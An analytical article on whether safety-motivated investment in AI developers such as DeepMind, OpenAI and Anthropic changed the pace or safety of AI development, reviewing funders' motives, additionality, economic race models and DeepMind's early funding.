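# Safety-motivated investment in AI companies and its counterfactual effect on AI development

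## Who invested, why, and what has to be compared

Safety-motivated investors fund developers of advanced artificial intelligence with the stated aim of making the technology less dangerous. Such investment dates to about 2011, when the London start-up DeepMind was raising its early money, and it later helped to launch OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. Critics object that the money also pays for more capable systems and adds a competitor to the field.

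The best-known of these investors is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and has warned for more than a decade that AI could end humanity. He invested in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. At the offer price of $83 a share, his stake was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he had paid, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, which drew on estimates by Forbes. Two months before the listing, he said that "we are racing to build a technology that could end humanity". ERR News' *WSJ: Estonian tech guru 'terrified' of AI yet set to make billions* reports that his friends and colleagues defended him by arguing that an investor less concerned about safety might have taken his place if he had stayed out. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this is true and whether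 it would be a good enough reason to invest.

### Rounds, shares and votes

Several of the investors came out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, and a main source of money for AI safety work. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports that Tallinn and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, grew close through that community. The movement also includes Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Effective altruists habitually ask what a gift achieves that would not have happened without it, and much of the argument over AI investments applies that question to the movement's own funders.

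A start-up raises money in rounds. In each round it sells new shares at an agreed price, which also sets a value for the whole company. The first large round is called the Series A, the next the Series B, and so on. The usual buyers are venture capital firms, which manage other people's money and expect a few great successes to pay for many failures. New shares reduce the percentage that existing shareholders own, which is called dilution. Someone who owns 10% of a company will own 8% after it sells a 20% stake to new investors. Tallinn put about $60 million into Anthropic's first two rounds, and later rounds had diluted his holding to an estimated 1.15% by the time of the listing.

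Ordinary shares carry votes, chiefly to elect the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. A company can also sell non-voting shares, which give the holder a portion of its value but no say in running it. Large investors sometimes negotiate a board seat. When Anthropic raised its Series C, for example, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital joined its board. Small shareholders' influence depends on the goodwill of the people running the company. Tallinn's stake in DeepMind reached about 1%, according to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*, which gave him little voting power, but he had access to the people in charge. A non-profit, which OpenAI was at its founding, has no shares to sell, so its funders are donors and any board seat has to be agreed separately.

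### A voice inside, or a rival outside

Some funders wanted to influence a company from inside, through a board seat, votes or access to its leaders. Tallinn's Newsweek essay, *I invest in AI. It's the biggest risk to humanity*, describes investing in DeepMind in 2011 and then in other AI companies to be "a voice of concern from the inside". Open Philanthropy (2017) explained this reasoning more fully when it recommended a grant to OpenAI. It expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, which included a board seat, and only secondarily from what the money would buy. A funder who reasons this way chooses a company because it is already important or soon will be. Open Philanthropy was looking for organisations that were trying to build transformative AI (AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution), were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers.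 It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best.

Others wanted to set up a competitor to an AI company whose lead they thought dangerous. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if "someone other than Google" got there first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence released through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Altman and Musk launched OpenAI that December. Musk particularly feared DeepMind, which was by then part of Google, and two months after the launch he told a colleague that it was causing him "extreme mental stress". Fortune (2023) reports that he had hoped OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google. He later complained about what OpenAI had become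 and started xAI, which offers a competing chatbot.

Investment in Anthropic combined the two motives. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was not focused enough on safety, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, so the company was a rival from the start. Tallinn, who led the Series A, also wanted a say in the company. He did not take a board seat but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his worries. The company's own announcements do not mention a feared developer. Anthropic (2021) said the first round would pay for research on reliable and steerable AI systems, and Anthropic said the second would pay for large-scale infrastructure to study the safety of models that need a lot of computing power.

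Tallinn's friends now say he also invested to make money from AI companies and give it to safety organisations. That was probably not his main reason at the time, since people familiar with the 2021 investment told CNBC, according to NDTV Profit, that he did not expect Anthropic to become profitable.

| Date | Company | Funders | Sum | Stated purpose | Feared developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
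| 2011 | DeepMind | Jaan Tallinn, among others | Tallinn's stake reached about 1% | A voice of concern inside the company | None |
| December 2015 | OpenAI (founding) | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and others | $1 billion pledged | AI that benefits humanity as a whole, without the need for profit | Google and its DeepMind |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years | A part in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance | None |
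| May 2021 | Anthropic, Series A | Tallinn (lead), Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave, Eric Schmidt, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and others | $124 million | Research on reliable, steerable AI | OpenAI, by press accounts |
| 2022 | Anthropic, Series B | Sam Bankman-Fried (lead), Tallinn and others | $580 million | Infrastructure for studying the safety of large models | OpenAI, by press accounts |
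| 2023 | xAI | Elon Musk, then outside investors | Billions of dollars over several rounds | An alternative to OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | Founded by Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, and two others, with venture money | Billions of dollars over several rounds | Safe superintelligence as the only product | None named |

Not everyone in the third column invested for safety reasons. Amazon Web Services sells computing power, and the venture firms behind the later companies had ordinary commercial reasons to invest.

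### What would have happened otherwise

The counterfactual impact of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The outcome being compared might be the year in which AI matches human experts, or the chance of a catastrophe. We can observe only what happened, so we have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and most of the disagreement over these investments is about how to make that estimate.

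Additionality measures only an investment's effect on funding, that is, the degree to which the money adds to what a company raises rather than replacing money others would have supplied. If an investor puts in m dollars, and the company raises F dollars with that investment and F₀ without it, additionality is (F − F₀)/m. Suppose an investor supplies $50 million of a $100 million round. If others would have supplied the full $50 million instead, additionality is zero. If they would have supplied only $40 million, it is 10/50, or 0.2. Additionality can exceed 1 when a respected backer draws in others who would not otherwise have invested.

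An investor with zero additionality can still have an impact, because the investor who would otherwise have taken their place would have asked the company for different things and kept the profits. Tallinn was counting on this, and told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". Ámbito reports that before investing in Anthropic, he asked Amodei to look for offers from venture capital funds, so that he would be taking another investor's place and adding nothing that might speed up AI. An investor like this ideally has additionality close to zero, whereas the founder of a rival company needs it to be high. In November 2015 Musk told Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, that announcing $100 million would make them sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and that they should announce $1 billion.

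When safety-motivated investors displace careless ones, the careless investors still have their money. A venture firm that loses its place in Anthropic's round may put the same sum into another AI company. Anthropic then has no more than it would have had, but the AI industry as a whole has more. How much this matters depends on whether cash or good AI companies were scarcer at the time. If venture firms had more cash than they could invest in good AI companies, the displaced money would mostly have gone into other kinds of business or sat idle.

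The result also depends on which action one is judging. Each investor in Anthropic's Series A might truthfully say that somebody else would have invested instead. But if every safety-minded funder had refused, and the researchers who trusted their judgement had refused to join, the company might have started later or smaller. The founders' decision to set up the company may have changed a great deal, even if no single investor's decision did.

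### Four questions for every case

The investments differ in size, date and legal form, but the same questions apply to all of them.

1. Would the money have come anyway? The useful evidence dates from the time of the investment: competing offers, the sums that similar start-ups were raising, and what the founders planned to do if a funder said no.
2. Did the company change the pace of AI? It could do so through its own research, or by provoking others. Race dynamics, the way competition leads developers to move faster or take less care than each would alone, can make a small company's effect much larger than its budget.
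3. Did it change how carefully companies build AI? This includes the company's own conduct and that of its competitors. Anthropic's supporters in particular hope for a race to the top, in which a careful competitor leads rivals to copy its safety practices.
4. What did the influence and the profits achieve? A board seat counts for something if its holder altered a decision. Profits count if they paid for safety work that had no other funder, and paid for it early enough to be of use.

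The usual answer to the first question is that someone else would have provided the money. That may well be right, but it is a claim about events that never happened, and the people who make it tend to have a stake in its being true, worth billions of dollars in Tallinn's case. OpenAI's founding shows how wrong such a forecast can be. When Musk proposed the $1 billion figure, he promised to cover whatever the other donors did not provide. If he could be relied on to do so, no other donor's gift made any difference. OpenAI (2015) announced commitments of $1 billion but expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. According to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Musk had resigned as co-chair in February 2018, according to OpenAI's timeline of the dispute. OpenAI is his opponent in court and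 chose what to publish, but that cannot explain so wide a gap between pledge and payment. A donor who relied on Musk's promise in 2015 could easily have been wrong to conclude that their own gift made no difference.

The date of an investment also matters. By 2026 investors were ready to put more than $100 billion into Anthropic's share offering, but that is weak evidence about who would have backed a company with no product in 2021, and weaker evidence about DeepMind in 2011. Tallinn's request that Amodei seek other offers is closer to the right kind of evidence. If Amodei received offers of about as much money at about the same time, they would settle whether others would have funded the company. In 2015 Altman started from the much broader premise that nobody could stop AI from arriving. Even if that is true, a new company might bring the arrival forward by several years.

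Even a good estimate of how much an investment in an AI company affected the field would not show whether the effect was good or bad. The worry about an ordinary charitable gift is usually that it will do little good, but money for an AI company may do harm. If the company is capable and rivals watch it closely, the investment could do much more good, but any harm would also be larger.

In January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the published emails told Musk that the plan to share AI openly was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever answered that OpenAI could share less of its science as it got closer to building AI. When Open Philanthropy explained its grant in 2017, it said that distributing AI broadly might reduce the risks or increase them. Tallinn had a similar doubt about Anthropic. He told Semafor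 in 2023 that he was glad to see a company focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation", because one more competitor might speed everyone up. He said of his own strategy that "Plan A failed." He still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, but he was not sure that it, or anyone, should be doing the work.

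## What economic models predict about funding a rival

Economists have studied a version of Tallinn's worry since the 1970s, beginning with how much sooner a discovery comes when one more firm joins the race to make it. Later models add a chance that the winner causes a disaster, and a separate literature asks when ethically motivated investors change what a company does. Economists didn't design these models to judge a particular investment in DeepMind or Anthropic. The models often disagree, but most of the disagreements depend on facts that researchers could try to establish.

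### How much sooner a third laboratory brings the finish

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, imagined n identical firms racing for one prize. Each pays for its research at the start, and the amount it pays sets its success rate h, the probability per year that it makes the discovery if nobody has yet. The first to succeed takes everything. The process has no memory, so a firm that has been trying for five years is no closer than one that began yesterday. The firms' efforts are also independent of one another, which means that their success rates add up. Somebody succeeds at a rate of nh per year, and the expected wait in years is

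1/(nh).

If h is 0.1, two firms can expect to wait 5 years, and a third firm of the same size cuts the wait to 3.3 years. But a new AI company does not add a whole firm's worth of researchers and chips to the world's supply. If it mostly hires its rivals' staff, so that total effort rises by only 5%, the combined success rate goes from 0.20 to 0.21 and the wait falls by about 3 months, to 4.76 years. An investor who had a 10% chance of being decisive, meaning that the company would not have started without that money, is responsible for a tenth of those 3 months on average, or about 9 days.

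These inputs are invented. The same formula can give 20 months or 9 days, depending on how much of the company's effort was new and how likely the investor was to be decisive, and nobody can observe either directly. An extra 5% of effort shortens the remaining time by roughly 5%, which is 3 months if the race has 5 years left and 11 months if it has 20. On this model, an early investor who thought AI was decades away had more reason to worry about speeding it up than a later investor who expected it soon, provided the extra effort continued until the race ended.

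The example holds each firm's effort fixed, whereas Loury let the firms react. A new entrant lowers every firm's chance of winning, so each spends less, but never by enough to delay the discovery. If three firms each cut back to a success rate of 0.08, the wait is 4.2 years. The reaction reverses in Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1980), where firms also pay running costs until somebody wins, and more rivals make each firm spend more. At a rate of 0.12 each, the wait falls to 2.8 years. AI developers commit money to data centres in advance and also pay researchers month by month, so it is unclear which model fits them better.

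### When earlier work counts

The memoryless assumption is hard to accept for AI, where a company with years of experiments behind it is plainly better placed than a beginner. In models where past work counts, an entrant's effect depends on how far behind it starts. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows, as an extreme case, that an arbitrarily small head start keeps followers out if both firms would lose money by staying in until the discovery. Gilbert's (2006) survey of this literature, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, points out that in such models new competitors do not change the leader's pace if they start far enough behind. Funding a small rival would then not speed up AI development, but the rival would also be useless as a counterweight to the leader.

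Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, got a different result by making success depend on both current spending and accumulated knowledge. The leader can reduce its effort because of what it already knows, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. When its rival learns more, a firm with a large stock of knowledge works harder, while a firm with a small stock works less. Doraszelski's example is the race to sequence the human genome. After the company Celera Genomics challenged the Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and stepped up its work, but Celera still finished a draft first. If a feared developer reacts this way, founding a rival speeds up that developer as well as adding a new company.

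An incumbent may also have been investing less in new products than a newcomer would. In Gilbert's example, a monopolist's new product would replace its old one, so the monopolist would gain only the difference in profit between the two. A newcomer would gain the new product's entire profit and so would have more reason to invest. However, AI companies seldom have exclusive rights to their methods, and several sell similar models. Gilbert finds that without exclusive rights, more competition generally weakens the incentive to do research, because each inventor expects a smaller share of the market.

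All these models assume that the size of the prize is fixed. In AI, a new company may persuade investors that the prize is larger than they thought, which would let every developer raise more money. Total effort could then rise by much more than the newcomer's own budget, and in that case the 5% in the example would be far too low.

### When a race makes the winner careless

AI that arrives earlier is not necessarily more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets timing aside and models how much safety competing teams give up to win. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

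If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the losing team's enmity. A disaster gives everyone 0. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than recklessness.

Take teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each such win is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival. In return it accepts an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

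s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both raise it. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 3 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 3 teams, e = 0.5 |
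|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 50% | 19% | 25% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 23% | 32% |

Adding a third team raises the risk or leaves it unchanged in every row. But halving the enmity lowers the risk here by more than the third team raises it, so an entrant that all sides trusted could reduce the risk overall. A company founded because its backers fear the leader winning is unlikely to do this, because it adds a team and its founders start with an enmity (e) close to 1.

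Adding teams raises the risk, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, adding a third team cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.9%. But the risk is already low with two teams, and AI companies know more about their rivals than the teams in this case do, because they publish test results and hire each other's staff.

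Although more information can make a race more dangerous, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own when µ and enmity are both low. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) separates two effects of information. Rivals have less reason to compete when they discover that they are far apart in capability, and more reason when they discover that they are close.

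In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all the teams want the same things, and each chooses its level of safety once. No team cares more than the others about a disaster, develops a precaution that others can copy, or slows down after seeing a rival do so. The model therefore cannot show whether a more careful entrant would help, as safety-motivated investors expected it to.

### Models in which a careful company helps

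*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, and both the pace of development and the risk rise. In this model, funding a new company would therefore speed up the race and raise the risk even if the investment only displaced other people's money and added nothing to the industry's total resources.

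In the model, giving money to an existing firm always brings the arrival date forward, but when there are few competitors it can also lower the risk, because the firm can afford more of both speed and safety. Backing an existing company therefore looks better in the model than founding a rival.

It also allows for an entrant that lowers the risk. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. A government project that put safety first could have the same effect. A private company would have more difficulty making the commitment convincing, because a start-up that must soon raise more money has to show its investors that it is keeping up, whereas a government can accept coming last.

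Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put numbers on the race. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N laboratories chooses how much of its computing power to spend on more capable models. It accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added up) by at least

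Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second also grows with N because there are more rivals to take the prize from. Laboratories bound by a common rule would need a reduction of only r.

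| Laboratories | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The row for three laboratories is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. The other rows show how much the number of competitors matters given that starting point. In these calculations, each new laboratory brings its own computing power but takes on part of a fixed total hazard. If it adds its own hazard instead, the existing laboratories may slow down, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five.

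Gan also examines how rivals respond when one laboratory restrains itself. Their odds of winning improve, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe, but those odds may also become more sensitive to their own speed. If there are N laboratories and the restraint is small, rivals slow down when the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving laboratory would be worth without it, and speed up when it is worth less. With two laboratories the threshold is 0, so the rival always slows down. The threshold is 3 with three laboratories and 8 with four. Restraint is thus more likely to slow rivals when there are few of them, but a careful company that enters the race increases the number of laboratories.

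Gan's model gives some support to OpenAI's original plan to share its work. If every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. This result does not apply when only one laboratory publishes.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. Both firms race if the risk is low enough, but if it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and even purely selfish firms can hold back to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last. Firms that also count the losses to society race in fewer circumstances, which is the clearest theoretical argument for having safety-minded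 people in charge of an AI company. The argument applies equally to a safety-minded board member at an existing company, because the model always has two firms.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that if new capabilities stay hidden for a while, a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that when the danger is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and that poor monitoring turns this into a war of attrition. Information about rivals therefore helps firms that can respond to each other, but it usually does harm in *Racing to the Precipice*, where firms choose only once.

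*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can also make firms wait, because each wants to learn from the others' experiments. Premature releases are more likely when first movers have an advantage and the firms' technologies are similar. That counts against funding a rival whose founders come from the developer the funder is worried about, since they are likely to build similar technology.

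### What changes when an investor with a conscience steps in

Tallinn's plan to displace "money that doesn't care" assumes that ordinary investors would have funded the company anyway. Oehmke and Opp analyse this situation in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, where profit-seeking investors will supply as much money as any company wants at the going rate of return. They find that a responsible fund can change what a company does only if it will accept a worse financial result in exchange for less harm than if it had not invested.

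Suppose a start-up can sell 20% of its shares for $100 million. It will be worth $500 million if it moves fast and $475 million if it takes expensive precautions, so the founders' 80% will be worth $400 million or $380 million. An investor who cares about safety but buys 20% at the usual price does not change the founders' incentive to move fast. If the investor instead accepts 15% for the same $100 million, on condition that the company takes the precautions, the founders' 85% is worth about $404 million, so they have a reason to agree. The investor's shares are then worth about $71 million, $29 million less than the investor paid. The condition must also be enforceable after the company has the money.

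If ordinary capital is that plentiful, a safety-motivated investor does little harm by displacing it. But in that case, an investor who pays the market price and sets no conditions also achieves nothing beyond earning the profits.

When companies are short of money, Oehmke and Opp recommend using responsible capital to help the cleaner firm grow. That works for a manufacturer whose clean factory does no damage, but an AI company that grows buys more chips and becomes a stronger competitor, which the race models suggest may itself be harmful. *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital* (Green and Roth, 2025) finds that a socially valuable firm can sometimes do more good by raising its profits than by increasing its social value directly. For an AI company, however, higher profits would attract more of the money from investors indifferent to safety that Tallinn wanted to displace.

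Green and Roth also study what happens when investors compete to own socially valuable assets, and find strategies that have more impact and earn higher returns than the usual ones. Because of this competition, an investor's money is unlikely to have much impact by itself in a round with several other bidders. Tallinn wanted other bidders, so his case has to rest on influence or on how he used the profits.

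In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compare two ways to influence a company. Exit means selling its shares or boycotting its products, and voice means using shareholder rights to change it. They find that voice leads to the best outcome for society if a majority of investors are even slightly socially responsible. For example, shareholders might vote on a precaution that would cost the company $10 million and prevent $100 million of damage to other people. A shareholder with 1% of the company would lose $100,000 if it passed, so she would vote for it even if she cared only about a thousandth as much about a stranger's dollar as about her own.

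Exit works less well than voice unless everyone is significantly responsible. An earlier version of *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020) shows that exit can leave things worse than if everybody were selfish. But if most investors are purely selfish, a responsible minority loses every vote, so exit is more effective.

The voting model leaves out access to the founders, which the early AI investors relied on more than votes. Shareholders also can't control what competitors do by voting at their own company. If they forced it to slow down, the developer they feared might take the lead.

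An investor who replaces an indifferent one can therefore change a company's conduct by paying for a binding condition, casting the deciding vote, or persuading the founders to do something they otherwise would not. If the investor does none of these, the company does what it would have done anyway, and the only difference is who gets the profits.

### Evidence that would separate the models

The first test of these models is how existing companies change their spending after a new one appears. Firms spend less in Loury's model but more in Lee and Wilde's, as do well-informed leaders in Doraszelski's. A leader that is far enough ahead doesn't change its spending. Budgets alone are poor evidence, because cheaper chips or a technical breakthrough would raise every company's spending at once. Companies' plans from just before and just after the new company's arrival are more useful, especially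 those of the competitor that lost the most staff or customers to it.

The new company's payroll and computing contracts would show how much of its effort was new rather than drawn from other companies. If its researchers came from other AI laboratories, the answer also depends on whether those laboratories replaced them, and with whom. If suppliers built extra computing capacity for the company, the case is closer to Gan's model, in which each entrant brings its own capacity. If the company outbid others for a fixed supply, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model fits better.

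A costly, public delay by one company would test the models in which credible restraint makes rivals slow down. It would support them if rivals then took longer over their own releases, and count against them if rivals hurried to fill the gap. Copied safety documents are weaker evidence than the time and staff that companies give to testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence on how well these work in the long run.

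The effect of funding a rival also depends on which companies cut corners. When capabilities are public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes more risks as the second team closes in. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that trailing developers take more risks. Pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid, unsafe kind. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early habits all encouraged unsafe choices. The experiment is limited as a guide to AI companies because its players were not executives and each bore the risk of their own choices. But if trailing companies are the ones that skimp on testing, a newcomer is itself dangerous until it catches up, however careful its founders are. It adds to the danger by catching up if leaders skimp when a rival gets close.

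The best evidence that investors changed a company's conduct is in the term sheets (the agreed conditions of an investment) and the board minutes. Influence would be suggested by an investor accepting a lower return than other bidders demanded in exchange for a promise about safety, or by one director's vote or a backer's objection changing a decision. An investor who paid the same price on the same terms as everyone else, and cannot name such a decision, can only show that the investment made a profit.

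## DeepMind, 2010 to 2014: early money and a voice inside

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program able to match people at most kinds of thinking. Legg, at least, already had the fears that later drew Tallinn to the company. In a 2009 lecture, he predicted that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 and warned that people might not be able to control it. When a listener asked how to stop it, Legg laughed and asked the listener the same question. Sebastian Mallaby, who published a biography of Hassabis in 2026, told Ferriss in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026) that this lecture led to the founding of DeepMind.

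### Half a company for $2.3 million

Hassabis had no product to offer investors, and a prominent AI researcher told him that his idea was "just nonsense". The Breakdown's *Investor relations is shaping the future*, which draws on Mallaby's book, describes how the founders won over David Gammon, a financier who saw AGI as a search for God's algorithm. Gammon would invest only if his wife and three sons agreed, so the founders went to his home and pitched to the whole family, including a boy in middle school. The family voted yes. Hassabis later said that he could not have got DeepMind off the ground without Gammon.

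More money came from Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder, through a small circle of people who took superintelligence seriously. Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for that circle, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky then introduced the pair to Thiel, according to Millicosm's *Book Review* of the biography. Yudkowsky had also convinced a sceptical Tallinn of the danger during a four-hour conversation in an airport restaurant in March 2009, Semafor reports.

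Thiel had been a strong chess player. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis caught Thiel's interest by talking about the balance between the bishop and the knight, and waited until the next day, at Thiel's house, to make his pitch. In December 2010 Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind.

That price is the best evidence that the company had few alternatives. It valued all of DeepMind at about $5 million, and a founder with a second serious offer would hardly have sold such a large stake at that valuation. Mallaby thinks there was "no plan B". He got much of his story from more than 30 hours of interviews with Hassabis, and founders tend to remember their early days as desperate, but the terms of the deal date from the time and support his view. Additionality in this first round was therefore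 probably close to 1. It may have been higher if Thiel's backing made later investors more willing to invest.

But Thiel did not invest for safety reasons. Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, championed the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end, and Shortform (2026) presents it as an example of a venture firm seeking improbable bets that the market had overlooked. According to LessWrong's *Book review* of the biography, Thiel no longer wanted to invest by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The field's growth would have given an investor who feared AI more reason to stay.

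People worried about AI helped DeepMind's first funding round mainly by providing an introduction to Thiel. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, partly because he "helped deepmind get funded" when hardly anyone respectable discussed AGI. Smoking Robot (2023) treats the post as a reply to Yudkowsky's attacks on Altman and his peers, so the post should not count as a considered estimate. The introduction may well have mattered, because few investors would listen. But Hodson recounts in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis was already in San Francisco in August 2010 to give a talk on how to build AGI, and he might have reached Thiel without help.

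### Tallinn and Musk arrive

Many accounts name Tallinn and Thiel as DeepMind's first funders. Tallinn has corrected this, saying that his investment fund took no part in the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. LittleSis, a database of powerful people and organisations, also lists the venture firm Horizons Ventures, the technology entrepreneur Scott Banister and Elon Musk among DeepMind's owners.

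The third round was close to a natural experiment in additionality. Hassabis was counting on it to raise $65 million, and had an AI that learned to play old Atari games to show investors. When the round was nearly complete, Founders Fund went back on a promise to invest $10 million. Hassabis found a replacement at the last moment, after DeepMind had come close to missing its payroll. Because someone else supplied the money, the additionality of that $10 million was near zero. Nobody could have been sure of this beforehand, and a second withdrawal might have caused the round to fail.

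Tallinn's contribution was smaller. A 1% stake was worth about $6.5 million when Google bought the company, and he probably paid less than that for it. If Hassabis could replace $10 million quickly, he could probably have replaced Tallinn's money too. The claim that additionality was highest at DeepMind because the alternatives were fewest is therefore right about Gammon and Founders Fund in 2010, but doubtful for Tallinn, who invested with safety in mind. The second round is harder to judge because it came soon after a first round that had attracted so few investors.

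By the third round, Google would also have been a fallback. Alan Eustace, an executive there, had written to Hassabis unprompted, saying that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, wanted to assemble AI teams. Without the third round, DeepMind might have sold itself to Google sooner and from a weaker position, so the investors in that round were partly paying for the founders' bargaining power.

Musk's motives are harder to classify than Thiel's or Tallinn's. He met Hassabis because Thiel had backed both of their companies. Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would keep humanity safe if anything went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis answered that AI could build its own rocket and follow people there. According to Mallaby, Musk said after a long silence that he wanted to do AI too. He later tried to buy DeepMind, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity. Mallaby thinks he wanted to be the dominant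 industrialist of the century, but he may have had both motives.

According to the LessWrong review, Musk bragged to Page about his stake in DeepMind, which possibly prompted Google to buy the company. Musk later called Google's control of AI a danger to the world, so his investment may have helped bring about an outcome he did not want.

### Why the founders sold

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $650 million, although Facebook had offered more. Hassabis tested Mark Zuckerberg over dinner by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing, found him as excited about them as about AI, and concluded that Zuckerberg did not understand how much AI mattered. Musk's bid failed because he did not have enough computing power. Page told Hassabis that he could spend his career trying to build something like Google, or join Google and use its resources to build AGI.

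The founders also obtained conditions. DeepMind kept its London headquarters and a degree of independence, according to AI Book Review's *Book Review* of the biography, and Google agreed to an ethics board. The founders turned down the highest bid, which resembles the financial sacrifice a responsible investor must make in Oehmke and Opp's model. But they chose Google mainly for its computers, so it is unclear how much of the price difference they gave up for safety.

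Mallaby thinks investors could not have kept DeepMind independent, because its research needed too much capital. Not long after the sale, DeepMind was spending $260 million a year on staff. At that rate, the whole third round would have lasted three months. The LessWrong review disagrees, pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money as independent companies, although with difficulty. But they raised most of it after AI had shown commercial promise, so they are weak evidence about 2014. If a safety-motivated investor could have changed DeepMind's course, it was probably by offering several years of funding as an alternative to Google, which would have taken much more money than a 1% stake.

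### What the voice achieved

Semafor describes Tallinn as a DeepMind board member but does not mention any decision he changed. He also had less to argue about than a worried director at an ordinary company, because Legg had been warning about superintelligence before DeepMind existed. Tallinn may have strengthened the founders' resolve or helped them think about the risks. That would have some value, but it is much harder to verify than a changed vote.

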